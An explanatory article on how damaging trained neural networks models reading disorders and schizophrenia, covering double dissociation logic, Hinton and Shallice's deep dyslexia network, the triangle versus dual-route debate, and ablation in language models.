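# What lesioned neural network models of brain disorders teach about inferring function from damage

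## What does it mean to lesion a neural network, and what is it meant to show?

Lesioning a neural network means deliberately removing or disturbing some of its parts after it has learned a task, then seeing which abilities it has lost. Psychologists began doing this in the late 1980s. They trained small networks to read words aloud or name objects, damaged them, and compared their errors with those of people who had suffered strokes or other brain injuries. Researchers who study large AI models now use a very similar method called ablation, in which they switch off or replace part of a model to learn what that part does. The terms overlap, but "lesion" is mostly used for brains and for damage meant to imitate a disorder, and "ablation" for analyzing artificial networks. Both methods rely on reasoning that neurologists developed by studying patients.

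### Reasoning from patients

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who had lost almost all his speech but seemed to understand what others said. After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and inferred that speech depended on that region. Medina and Fischer-Baum, in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* (2017), still count the report among the textbook cases of their field. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with the opposite problem, who spoke fluently but understood speech poorly. Their damage was further back in the left hemisphere.

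If someone can no longer speak after losing a brain region, then speech needed that region. A scan showing that the region is active during speech is weaker evidence, because the region could be active for some incidental reason. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, calls lesion evidence powerful in principle because it bears on causes, whereas most brain imaging yields correlations.

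It is hard to know exactly what the damaged region was needed for. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber took up this problem in 1955, in an argument that Davies reconstructs in detail in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, but this alone does not show that the temporal lobes are specialised for vision. Teuber knew the experiments of Karl Lashley, who had found that rats could no longer run a maze they had learned after the destruction of any sufficiently large piece of cortex, wherever it was. Lashley had also argued that one area may serve both simple and complex functions, and that damage may take away the complex ones first. A patient with temporal damage might therefore fail a visual test and pass a test of touch even if the temporal lobes serve both senses, because vision is more easily impaired.

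Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, who fails on touch but passes on vision. That patient's results could not be explained by vision being more fragile than touch. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation and said that "conclusive proof" required it. Commentators soon pointed out that this was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz, one of the earliest, later called double dissociation "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

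From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists applied the argument to the mind rather than the brain. They cared more about which components the mind has than where those components are in the brain, so they dropped Teuber's condition that the two patients have damage in different places. For them, a single dissociation is a case where damage impairs one task much more than another. A double dissociation is a pair of opposite single dissociations, in which one patient does much worse on task 1 than on task 2 and another does the reverse.

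Reading aloud provides a well-known pair of contrasting disorders. English has regular words such as "tint", whose pronunciation follows from the spelling, and irregular words such as "pint", whose pronunciation readers have to know. Good readers can also pronounce non-words they have never seen, such as "wint". Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives the scores of two patients. KT, who had surface dyslexia, read 100% of regular words and non-words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90% of real words correctly but could not read even the simplest non-words.

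KT's scores alone could mean only that irregular words are harder and a damaged reading system loses the hard items first. WB's scores make that explanation much less plausible, because WB kept most real words and lost the non-words that KT read perfectly. Many psychologists concluded that there are two routes from print to speech. One looks up whole words in a mental store, and the other converts letters into sounds by rule. On this dual-route account, KT's injury damaged the store and WB's damaged the rules. As Bullinaria points out, the same scores also fit modules arranged one after the other, and critics have looked for explanations that need no separate modules.

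### What the reasoning assumes

Inferring the structure of normal reading from KT's errors requires further premises, which the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza made explicit in the 1980s, most fully in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986).

The first assumption is modularity, the idea that the mind consists of components that work somewhat independently of one another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules have a list of further properties, but Davies says the argument from patients does not need them. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), add an anatomical assumption, that damage to one place in the brain can impair one such component and spare the rest. This is needed because components that were separate in function but thoroughly intermingled in the tissue would always fail together.

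Caramazza's second premise, transparency, is that a damaged mind is the normal mind with a local modification. On this view, damage may weaken or delete components but does not create new ones. Caramazza recognized that if patients' minds developed a new structure after an injury, we could not use their performance to learn about the old one. The premise does allow patients to compensate by using intact components in new ways. It is closely related to what writers on neural networks call the locality assumption, that damage to one part leaves the other parts working as before.

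The final premise, universality, is that all healthy people share the same basic arrangement of components. This premise is why a single patient can matter so much. The leading model of memory in the 1960s held that new material reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. After a head injury, a patient known as KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he performed normally on a standard test of learning pairs of words. That should have been impossible if the model was right. His scores helped move opinion towards models with a separate route into long-term memory. This inference assumes that KF's memory was built like everyone else's before the injury.

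Fischer-Baum and Campana observe that researchers who rely on brain imaging must also assume modularity and universality, so only transparency is specific to the study of damage. They also report that practitioners treat these assumptions pragmatically and cite the success of the research programme as the best evidence for them. That defence has some force where other methods have confirmed a conclusion first drawn from patients, but it is close to circular where patients are the only evidence.

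### A network that learns to read

For a long time, theories in this tradition were diagrams, with boxes for components and arrows for the information passing between them. In 1988 the psychologist Mark Seidenberg complained that such diagrams were too vague to run as computer programs. Nobody could tell whether the proposed mechanism would produce the errors it was supposed to explain.

A connectionist model does run. It is a small artificial neural network built as a theory of some human ability. Its units are simple elements, loosely based on neurons, and each holds a number called its activation. Each connection between two units has a weight, another number, which sets how strongly the one drives the other up or down. Most of the networks that psychologists have damaged contain an input layer, an output layer and a hidden layer between them. In a model of reading aloud, the input layer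 holds a code for the spelling of a word and the output layer a code for its pronunciation. Nobody gives the hidden units a meaning in advance. Each hidden or output unit *i* multiplies the activations of the units *j* in the layer before it by the weights, adds up the results, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

output of *i* = sigmoid( Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* × activation of *j* )

The weights come from training. The network starts with arbitrary ones and gets most words wrong. For each word, a learning procedure compares the output with the correct pronunciation, computes an error *E*, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

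change in *wᵢⱼ* = −η × ∂*E*/∂*wᵢⱼ*

Here ∂*E*/∂*wᵢⱼ* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the network pronounces nearly all the words correctly, and often new ones too.

Such a network stores what it has learned about different words in the same weights. Bullinaria shows this with a half-trained reading network, which he trained further on one word at a time while tracking the error on "tint". Training on "dint" improved "tint", because the two endings require the same weight changes. It even helped more than training on "tint" itself, which the network already read quite well. Training on "pint" made "tint" worse, and training on "comb" hardly affected it. Cutting a connection is therefore likely to affect many words at once, unlike crossing out a single box in a diagram.

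Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe the general procedure for studying a disorder with a connectionist network. The modeller trains the network on patterns that represent the relevant domain, damages it, for instance by cutting connections or deleting units, examines how its behaviour has changed, and draws a conclusion about the mind. The modeller usually sets the severity of the damage with a single number, and the connections or units to remove are then chosen at random. Two lesions of equal severity can therefore have different effects, so the modeller has to lesion the network many times and average the results. Caramazza had objected to averaging over patients because researchers cannot assume that patients' injuries are alike. A modeller can at least start each time from the same undamaged network, and knows exactly what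 each lesion removed.

### Language models and ablation

A large language model is also a neural network that learns by small adjustments of its weights. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Present-day models can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, whereas the connectionist reading models were tiny.

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains for non-specialists. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. In "the keys that the man dropped are", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to choose between "is" and "are".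 A feed-forward layer, which resembles the hidden layer of the older networks, then processes the vector at each position separately.

Neither of them replaces the vector that it reads. Each adds its own contribution to it:

vector after the layer = vector before + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

The vector at each position is thus a running sum, called the residual stream, and the model computes the probability of each possible next token from the final sum. Deleting an attention head leaves one term out, so every later component receives a slightly different sum.

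Ablation applies the reasoning of Broca and Teuber to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare it to the practice in neuroscience of damaging a brain region and, if some behaviour suffers, inferring that the region is involved in producing it. The researcher may set the activity of part of a network to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts, with noise, or with its value on another text. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also apply the logic of dissociations to artificial networks, and recommend double dissociations as stronger evidence in both brains and networks.

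Millière and Buckner recount that in the early days of connectionism, researchers disabled units at random to learn about networks in general. They found that performance declined gradually as the damage grew, much as it often does in brains, and called this graceful degradation. Researchers also use targeted ablation to find out what particular units do.

Artificial networks also permit activation patching, an experiment rarely feasible in a brain. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and records its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces the activity of one part with that part's recorded activity from the sentence about France. If the model now answers "Paris", that part carried information the model uses to pick the answer. Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a part. Patching, as He and colleagues note, can show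 that changing the part is enough to change the behaviour, but leaves open whether the model could have produced the behaviour by other means.

Researchers have much more control over lesions in language models than in patients. Medina and Fischer-Baum note that nobody who works with patients chooses where the lesion falls, whereas Geiger and colleagues write that a network's activity can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision. Inferring function from damage still depends on Caramazza's premises. A model whose weights stay fixed during the test cannot heal or relearn, which removes one threat to transparency, but it is still unclear whether the intact parts work as before when their input changes. Universality becomes the question of whether a finding about one model holds for another.

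### Two directions of inference

A lesion can support two quite different conclusions.

One kind of inference runs from damage to function. The investigator knows where the damage is, sees which ability has been lost, and concludes that the damaged part served that ability. Broca reasoned this way about the frontal lobe, and so does a researcher who ablates an attention head and reports what the head is for. The conclusion is wrong if the ability disappeared for another reason, for example because the lesion disrupted other parts that produced it.

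The other inference runs from resemblance to cause. The investigator knows exactly how the network was built and damaged, but not what caused the patient's disorder. If the damaged network makes the same errors as the patient, the investigator concludes that the disorder comes from a similar injury to a similar system. This inference fails if a network of another design, or the same network damaged in another way, would have made those errors too. A resemblance is therefore the strongest evidence when rival theories cannot match it. Shelton and Caramazza argue that, in general, the theory to prefer is the one that explains both normal performance and the various ways in which the system breaks down. By this standard, a connectionist model of reading must read well before it is damaged and make the same kinds of errors as patients afterwards.

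Cognitive neuropsychology sought both conclusions from early on. In 1984 Max Coltheart, one of its founders, wanted the field to test models of the normal mind against disorders and to explain precisely what had gone wrong in a given patient and what remained intact. These aims can conflict. A dual-route theorist infers from KT's disorder that normal readers have a store of whole words and that KT had lost part of it. But Bullinaria's networks have no such store. They learn regular and irregular words on the same connections, and after damage they too make errors like those of surface dyslexia. Anyone who infers the cause of KT's disorder from that resemblance will doubt that KT ever had a separate store of whole words.

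Most ablation studies of language models aim only to infer what a model's parts do from the effects of damaging them, not to model patients. Since 2025, however, some researchers have damaged language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, so it matters again how closely the damaged model resembles patients.

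## How did damaged reading networks reproduce dyslexia?

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder, caused by brain damage, in which people sometimes read a word aloud as another word with a related meaning. A patient known as DE read "night" as "sleep". The two words share no letters, so DE had evidently understood some of the printed word's meaning.

The same patients also make visual errors, in which the response looks like the printed word. DE, for example, read "scandal" as "sandals". In mixed errors, the response resembles the word in both appearance and meaning, as when a patient reads "shirt" as "skirt". Occasionally a visual error seems to lead to a semantic one. Patient GR read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Nearly all of these patients find concrete words easier than abstract ones, and they cannot read even simple non-words aloud.

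*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) explains why this combination of symptoms was a puzzle. The trouble with non-words is easy to explain if the patients have lost the route that converts letters into sounds. They would then have to go from print to meaning and from meaning to pronunciation. A semantic error, such as reading "night" as "sleep", could come from a slip between meaning and pronunciation, and a visual error, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", could come from a slip between print and meaning. In a diagram of boxes and arrows these slips happen in different places, so many patients should make semantic errors and no visual ones. But reviews in the 1980s found both kinds of error together in virtually every case. By 1990 Caramazza, Argye Hillis and colleagues had described three patients who made semantic errors and few or no visual ones, but they were exceptions.

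One proposal was that the symptoms of deep dyslexia occur together because the components involved lie close together in the brain, so a stroke tends to damage several of them. But this doesn't explain why patients make mixed errors. Another proposal was that deep dyslexics read with the right hemisphere. This is hard to reconcile with at least one patient who had many of the symptoms and lost the ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere. Even if deep dyslexics do read with the right hemisphere, that wouldn't explain how it produces these errors.

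### Hinton and Shallice's network

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a network that made semantic, visual and mixed errors after a single lesion. The network mapped a word's spelling to its meaning and had no route from letters to sounds. They assumed that route was already lost and modelled what remained.

The network learned 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Each of its 28 input units stood for one letter in one position. Each of its 68 output units stood for a feature of meaning, such as "has legs", "made of metal" or "found on farms", and the average word had about 15 features. "Cat" and "rat" therefore had similar meanings, while "cat" and "cot" had similar spellings but quite different meanings. Plaut and Shallice later checked that words with similar spellings were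 no more likely than other words to have similar meanings. Of all pairs of words, 36% were visually similar, 18% semantically similar and 6.2% both, close to the 6.5% expected if the two kinds of similarity were independent.

A layer of 40 intermediate units connected the letters to the meanings. Hinton and Shallice added 60 clean-up units, with connections to and from the meaning units, which let combinations of features affect other features. For example, something green and found in woods is probably living, although neither feature implies this by itself. Hinton and Shallice included only a quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300.

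The loop made the network recurrent, meaning its activity could circulate and change over time. For each word, the units updated their activations seven times. Training worked much as in the simpler networks, except that it counted the error over the last three updates. After about 1,000 passes through the 40 words, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value.

Hinton and Shallice then removed a random share of the units in one layer or of the connections between two layers, or added random noise to the weights. They repeated each lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time. A damaged network rarely produces the exact meaning of any word, so they needed a rule for what counted as a response. They treated the output and each word's meaning as vectors and measured the angle between them:

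similarity = (output · meaning) / (|output| × |meaning|)

The word closest to the network's output counted as the response if its similarity was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than that of any other word. Otherwise, the network was scored as giving no answer. Reading "cat" as "cot" was a visual error, because the words share at least one letter. Reading it as "dog" was a semantic error, because both words belong to the same category. "Rat" was a mixed error because it met both criteria, and "mug" was unrelated because it met neither.

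With so few words, many errors will look meaningful by chance. Hinton and Shallice therefore compared the errors with those of a network that picks words at random. Plaut and Shallice did the same for a rebuilt copy of the network and for a redesigned version that had no direct connections between meaning units and learned from slightly noisy letters. The figures are percentages of all wrong words.

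| Network and damaged connections | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, letters to intermediate units | 30.3 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Copy, intermediate units to meaning | 8.1 | 46.5 | 41.9 | 3.5 |
| Redesigned, letters to intermediate units | 46.7 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Redesigned, intermediate units to meaning | 29.8 | 16.8 | 36.5 | 16.8 |
| Random choice of words | 29.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 52.2 |

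An error type is above chance if its ratio to unrelated errors is higher than random choice would produce. Random choice gives about six visual errors for every ten unrelated ones. In the second row, there are more than twice as many visual as unrelated errors, so visual errors are above chance even though they make up only 8.1% of the total. By this measure, Hinton and Shallice found all three kinds of error above chance for every lesion except one. The exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which did little harm. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings produced relatively more semantic ones.

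They also asked whether mixed errors were more than coincidences. Some visual errors will happen to be close in meaning, and some semantic errors will happen to share a letter. If that were all, the rate of mixed errors would follow from the rates *V* and *S* of purely visual and purely semantic errors and the chances *v* and *s* that two random words are similar in each way:

expected mixed errors = *V* × *s*/(1 − *s*) + *S* × *v*/(1 − *v*)

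This gives about 20% for the first row of the table, well below the observed 36.5%. Hinton and Shallice found such an excess for all but one type of lesion. The two patients whom researchers had tested for it also showed it.

The network often retained part of a word's meaning even when it gave no answer. After losing all connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 40% of words correctly and gave no response to the rest. In 92% of the trials without a response, its output was still closest to the correct category, compared with 20% expected by chance.

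### Why one lesion causes several kinds of error

Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which is a problem when "cat" and "cot" mean such different things. The letters first produce a rough pattern over the meaning units, and the recurrent connections of the clean-up loop then pull this pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. Each familiar meaning is an attractor, a stable pattern that the network settles into from nearby ones. The set of starting patterns that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. "Cat" and "cot" can start close together and still lead to different meanings, as long as they start in different basins.

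This sketch shows the basins along a line, but a real basin lies in a space with 68 dimensions, one for each feature. The stars are the exact meanings, the vertical bars are the borders between basins, *o* is where the spelling COT starts, and *x* is where CAT starts.

```
               cot                 cat             dog
Intact    |     *      o   |  x     *       |       *     |
Lesion A  |     *      o      x  |  *       |       *     |
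Lesion B  |     *      o   |        *       |  x    *     |
```

Lesion A damages the clean-up loop and shifts a border between basins. CAT starts at the same point as before, but that point is now in the basin of "cot", so the network makes a visual error even though the damage is entirely within the system for meaning. Lesion B damages the path from the letters, so CAT starts in the wrong place, in the basin of "dog", which is nearby because dogs and cats share many features. The intact clean-up loop then turns a poor pattern for "cat" into a good one for "dog".

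Either lesion can also cause the other kind of error. Damage near the letters may blur the difference between A and O, so that the network reading CAT starts where it should start for COT, and a distorted border may shift part of the "cat" basin into the "dog" basin. Because the basins have to separate words that look alike while keeping related meanings close together, damage almost anywhere produces errors based on both kinds of similarity. "Rat" is an especially likely mistake because it looks like "cat" and is related in meaning.

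The same idea has some support from people without brain damage. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001), in *Connectionist modelling*, found that an attractor network reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors people make when reading degraded words. If healthy readers also settle into attractors, the evidence for the network's explanation of deep dyslexia doesn't come only from patients.

### What survived a change of design

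Hinton and Shallice had shown all this with essentially one design, so an incidental choice in that design could have produced the result. Plaut and Shallice built five alternatives. One had no direct connections between meaning units, another had fewer units but all possible connections between layers, and a third did its clean-up before the meaning units. The fourth used its intermediate units as clean-up units too, and the fifth was a hybrid. They lesioned each network 20 times at nine levels of severity.

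All the networks made visual, semantic and mixed errors above chance after damage at nearly every site. The excess of mixed errors was less robust. For the redesigned network in the table, the formula predicts about 20% after damage near the letters, but the observed figure is 14.9%. Plaut and Shallice found the excess only where the intermediate units helped to form the attractors, or in the copy of the original, whose attractors they thought were weaker. The most vulnerable set of connections also varied between designs.

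These variations also allowed a more direct test of the explanation. If wrong words come from intact attractors cleaning up a damaged pattern, a network lesioned after its last attractors should fail to respond instead of giving wrong words. Plaut and Shallice removed 30% of the connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units in two of the networks. The network with its clean-up loop after the lesion read 43% of words correctly and gave a wrong word for 4%. The network with its loop before the lesion read only 14% correctly but gave essentially no wrong words.

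They next replaced the artificial rule for counting responses with a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds. Lesions between meaning and sound produced the same mixture of errors, except that the wrong words now resembled the correct ones more in sound than in spelling. Damage to the last clean-up loop, the one for sounds, again produced almost no wrong words. The longer network also made errors like reading "sympathy" as "orchestra" by way of "symphony". In one case, the damaged first half turned BOG into a meaning closest to "dog", and the intact second half pronounced it as "rat". Researchers had generally assumed that such errors needed two lesions.

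Another worry was that back-propagation, the standard learning procedure, seems to require error signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, which is biologically implausible. Plaut and Shallice therefore trained a deterministic Boltzmann machine, in which every connection runs in both directions. It learns by comparing two runs, one with only the input fixed and one with the correct answer fixed as well, and changes each weight according to how much the joint activity of the two connected units differs between the runs. Lesions at every site produced all three kinds of error, and the damaged network also made an excess of mixed errors. It settled faster on visual errors than on semantic ones, which might explain why some patients are more confident in their visual errors.

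The co-occurrence of errors seems to depend on attractors rather than on the details of one network. But the comparisons all used the same 40 words and hand-made features, and in the redesigned network, seven of those words produced 56% of the semantic errors. The networks also gave wrong words much less often than patients do, on about 4% of trials in the first row of the table. Plaut and Shallice suggest that this is partly because patients have far more words to choose from. Patients who make semantic errors but hardly any visual ones are harder to explain with these networks, because even damage between meaning and sound produced errors that somewhat resembled the correct word in form.

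### Concrete and abstract words

The original network learned only concrete words, so it could not address the difference between a concrete word like "lock" and an abstract one like "lack". In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991), the network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter. The concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7. This difference followed an earlier proposal by the psychologist Gregory Jones, who had found that people can more easily say things about a word like "dog" than about a word like "idea", and that this ease closely tracks how readily they can imagine what the word stands for.

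Concrete words have more features than abstract words, so the clean-up loop forms stronger attractors for them. Abstract words depend more on the direct path from their letters, so damage to that path impaired them more. The patient KF showed the same pattern, reading 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract ones. The network also made more visual errors on abstract words and tended to replace words with more concrete ones, as several patients do.

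After severe damage to the clean-up loop, the network instead read abstract words better than concrete ones, because it had lost the mechanism that helped concrete words most. This matched a very unusual patient, CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Psychologists had taken the contrast between CAV and patients with deep dyslexia as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word, and the network's reversal became an important example in the later argument about double dissociations.

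This explanation depends more on the model's assumptions than the explanation of visual and semantic errors does. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract words, and the advantage for concrete words follows fairly directly from that. The reversal, in which abstract words had the advantage, is more impressive because they had not expected it.

### Two models of the other dyslexias

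Deep dyslexia was a good case for connectionists because their rivals had no worked-out explanation of it. Surface and phonological dyslexia, the disorders of KT and WB, were more contested because dual-route theorists already had an explanation of both. Eventually, they also had a model they could lesion.

Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, gives a more detailed version of the dual-route account. In it, spellings, pronunciations and meanings have separate stores, and surface dyslexia comes from damage to the spelling store. The rule route works through a word from left to right. It pronounces "maid" correctly but makes "said" rhyme with it. In the computer version, the dual-route cascaded model, each known word has its own unit, and the programmers choose the components.

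*A Connectionist Approach to Word Reading and Acquired Dyslexia* (Plaut, 1998) explains the connectionist alternative, the triangle model, whose corners are spelling, sound and meaning. Like Bullinaria's networks, the model has no store of whole words. It also has no separate rules, and each path contributes to every word. An early version, trained on about 3,000 words, read non-words poorly, but a better code for letters and sounds largely fixed this in 1996.

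The triangle model also has two paths from spelling to sound, one direct and one through meaning. If the path through meaning helps to pronounce a rare irregular word such as "sew" during training, there is less error left for the direct path to correct, so the direct path never fully learns the word. When Plaut and colleagues removed the support from meaning in their 1996 model, the direct path still read regular words and non-words well but made errors on rare irregular words, which is the pattern of surface dyslexia. The direct path was undamaged and made these errors because it had never fully learned the words.

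The two models differ on whether semantic dementia, a progressive disease in which people lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean, should itself cause surface dyslexia. The triangle model predicts that it will. In the dual-route model, reading "sew" aloud doesn't require knowing its meaning, so patients would develop surface dyslexia only if the disease also spread to the areas that store whole words. Lambon Ralph, Ellis and Franklin pointed to several patients who had a poor grasp of meaning but not the expected reading problems.

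In *SD-Squared* (2007), Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested the prediction with 100 observations of 51 patients. Scores on tests of meaning that involved no reading accounted for half of the variation in how well patients read rare irregular words. Three patients initially read normally despite a clear loss of meaning, and two read badly with only a mild loss, but all five got worse as the disease progressed. Woollams and colleagues explained these exceptions by differences in how much each patient had relied on meaning before the illness. This explanation is plausible but hard to check after the fact. It also relaxes the assumption of universality, because the same lesion could then have different effects on people whose reading systems had the same components when healthy.

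Coltheart, Jeremy Tree and Steven Saunders responded by varying the damage to each route of the dual-route model to match the same observations. They argued that the result fitted the patients better than the triangle model did. *Computational modelling of the effects of semantic dementia* (2010) concluded more broadly that the dual-route model did better on the acquired dyslexias as a whole, partly because the 2007 triangle model could not reproduce how patients perform when deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Coltheart had argued that connectionist models in general have difficulty with this task. A model with a unit for "riddle" and none for "biddle" can easily tell them apart. The triangle model had relied on meaning to do so, but some patients with severe loss of meaning still do the task normally. Plaut and Shallice's Boltzmann machine could distinguish words it could no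 longer read from non-words, but its vocabulary was only 40 words and it also relied partly on meaning.

*SD-Squared Revisited*, by Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, gave the connectionist reply. Its most telling objection was to how Coltheart and colleagues had fitted the dual-route model. They had generated 40,200 damaged versions of the model and selected the closest match for each of the 100 observations. Some of the matches implied recovery, although the disease only gets worse. Damage to the rule route fell from one test to a later one in 27% of cases, and damage to the word store fell in 10%. For one patient, VH, the best match had 47.5% damage to the rule route at one test, then 20%, then 9.5%. With so many versions to choose from, Coltheart's team was partly fitting the noise in the patients' scores.

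The reply also claimed, less convincingly, that the triangle model fitted better once the comparison was fair. Woollams and colleagues compared the intercepts of regression lines. For the patients and the triangle model, the intercept gave the expected reading score when meaning was completely lost. For the dual-route model, it gave the expected score with no damage, so it was bound to be much higher. Woollams and colleagues also added noise to the triangle model to match the patients' average score on non-words, and were free to choose how much. Neither team simulated the loss of meaning itself, since the dual-route model had no working system for meaning and the triangle model used a signal that stood in for one. Coltheart, Tree and Saunders answered in *Postscript* with a list of what the two sides still agreed and disagreed on.

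Coltheart and colleagues had suggested that the disease causes surface dyslexia when it reaches a particular area towards the back of the left temporal lobe. The scans count against this version of the dual-route explanation, because two of the patients had surface dyslexia without visible shrinkage there. But the dual-route model doesn't specify where its components are, so its defenders can propose another area. The triangle model better explains why reading and meaning decline together, while the dual-route model better explains why some patients can still recognise words whose meaning they have lost.

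### From symptoms back to damaged parts

A single lesion to a network produced semantic, visual and mixed errors together, so inferring a separate damaged part from each symptom of deep dyslexia can overcount the damage. Hinton and Shallice still had to assume some additional damage, namely that the patients had lost the route from letters to sounds.

It is also hard to infer where a lesion is from the kinds of error it causes. Plaut and Shallice concluded this after finding the same kinds at almost every lesion site. The proportions are more informative, but only to someone who already knows the network's design. In the redesigned network, damage near the letters caused nearly three visual errors for every semantic one, and damage nearer the meanings caused slightly fewer visual than semantic errors. In the copy of the original, damage near the letters caused only about 1.2 visual errors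 for every semantic one. A patient with equal numbers of both could therefore have a lesion near the letters in a system like the original, or nearer the meanings in a system like the redesigned one.

A failure on a word also doesn't mean that the word is missing. If patients made errors because some words had gone from a mental store, they should always be able to read the words they say instead. But the patient GR read "thunder" as "storm" and "storm" as "thunder". Plaut and Shallice rarely saw such reversals in their networks, but one lesion made a network read "mat" as "mud" and "mud" as "mat". The network still had both meanings and could reach each one from the other word's spelling.

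The opposite mistake is to assume that a diagnosis always reflects damage to the same part. Nickels, Biedermann and colleagues (2008), in *Computational modelling of phonological dyslexia*, lesioned the dual-route model to match three people with that disorder and found no single lesion that fitted all of them. Matching one person required adding noise to the units for speech sounds, while matching the other two required slowing the rule route so that it waited longer before processing each new letter. Recovery may also make the original damage harder to infer. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, retrained a damaged reading network to investigate whether relearning helps create the pattern of symptoms that clinicians eventually see.

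Some symptoms may not correspond to any part of the system. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still read 75% of food words correctly, but at most 34% of the words in any other category. In a patient, this would look like evidence of a separate store for food words. When they trained a second network the same way but from different random starting weights, the same lesion did not spare food words.

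## What did damaged networks show about schizophrenia?

Schizophrenia is a psychiatric disorder whose symptoms include hallucinations, delusions, disorganised speech and difficulty paying attention. A stroke can cause dyslexia by destroying one area of the brain, but schizophrenia has no such focal lesion for modellers to copy, so they disturbed whole layers of a network, or the way it learned, and compared its behaviour with that of patients.

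Several biological findings about schizophrenia each suggested a different way to damage a network. The drugs that relieve psychosis block dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs, and drugs that increase dopamine activity can bring on psychosis. There was also evidence that patients have too little dopamine activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Finally, the frontal cortex loses 30–40% of the connections between its neurons during adolescence, not long before schizophrenia typically begins.

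### Weakening the units for context

Cohen and Servan-Schreiber (1992), in *Context, Cortex, and Dopamine*, traced several difficulties of patients with schizophrenia to a single problem with holding context in mind. They used "context" to mean information that helps a person choose a response but isn't part of it, such as the instructions for a task or the topic of a sentence.

They built a separate network for each of three tests. Each network had a group of units for context, which they identified with the prefrontal cortex. They simulated a shortage of dopamine by making these units less responsive. The activation of a unit was

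activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gain × net input) + bias))

The net input is the usual weighted sum, and the bias is a constant that keeps activation low when there is no input. The gain sets how strongly the unit responds to its input. With a bias of 1, a net input of 2 gives an activation of 0.73 at the normal gain of 1.0, but only 0.55 at a gain of 0.6. An inhibitory input of −2 gives 0.05 at the normal gain and 0.10 at the lower one. With no input, the activation is 0.27 at both gains. Lower gain weakens the effects of both excitation and inhibition but does not change the unit's resting activity.

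In the Stroop test, people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. This is hard when the word RED appears in green ink, because people have had much more practice reading words than naming colours. In three studies, patients took an average of 0.53 seconds to read a word, against 0.42 for healthy people. They took 1.47 seconds to name the colour of a conflicting word, against 1.04. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber's network had one path for words and another for colours, and received more training on words. Its context units represented the instruction to name the colour and strengthened the colour path. When Cohen and Servan-Schreiber lowered the gain of these units to 0.6, the network became slower at everything, and slowest of all on conflicting words.

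The patients' times could also reflect a general slowness that affects the hardest condition most. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber tested this by slowing every unit in the network until it read words as slowly as the patients did. The extra delay on conflicting words was then no longer disproportionate. Making the network wait for more activation before responding gave similar results. Neither of these general faults could therefore explain the patients' particular difficulty with conflicting words, but a fault in the context units could explain their general slowness as well.

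In one version of the continuous performance test, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever a letter repeats, so the context they need is the previous letter. The trained network made no errors, so Cohen and Servan-Schreiber added random noise until it performed like healthy people, who typically miss 17% of the targets and give false alarms 5% of the time. Lowering the gain of the context units to 0.6 raised the misses to 44.9% and the false alarms to 8.9%, close to the scores of patients with schizophrenia.

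The last test used ambiguous words. "Pen" usually means a writing tool, but in "you can't keep chickens without a pen" it means an enclosure. Patients chose the usual meaning too often when the clause about chickens came first, but not when it came second. The network showed the same pattern at a gain of 0.6. It could use its weakened representation of the context immediately, but noise overwhelmed the representation if the network had to maintain it while processing the next word.

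Critics often object that a model with many adjustable settings can fit anything. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber replied that they had adjusted the other settings only to match healthy people, and had then changed only the gain. However, they had no measurement of how much dopamine activity patients lack, so they chose 0.6, the value that best fit all three tests together. The model's agreement with the tests is therefore weaker evidence than three successful predictions would have been, but stronger than if each test had needed its own value.

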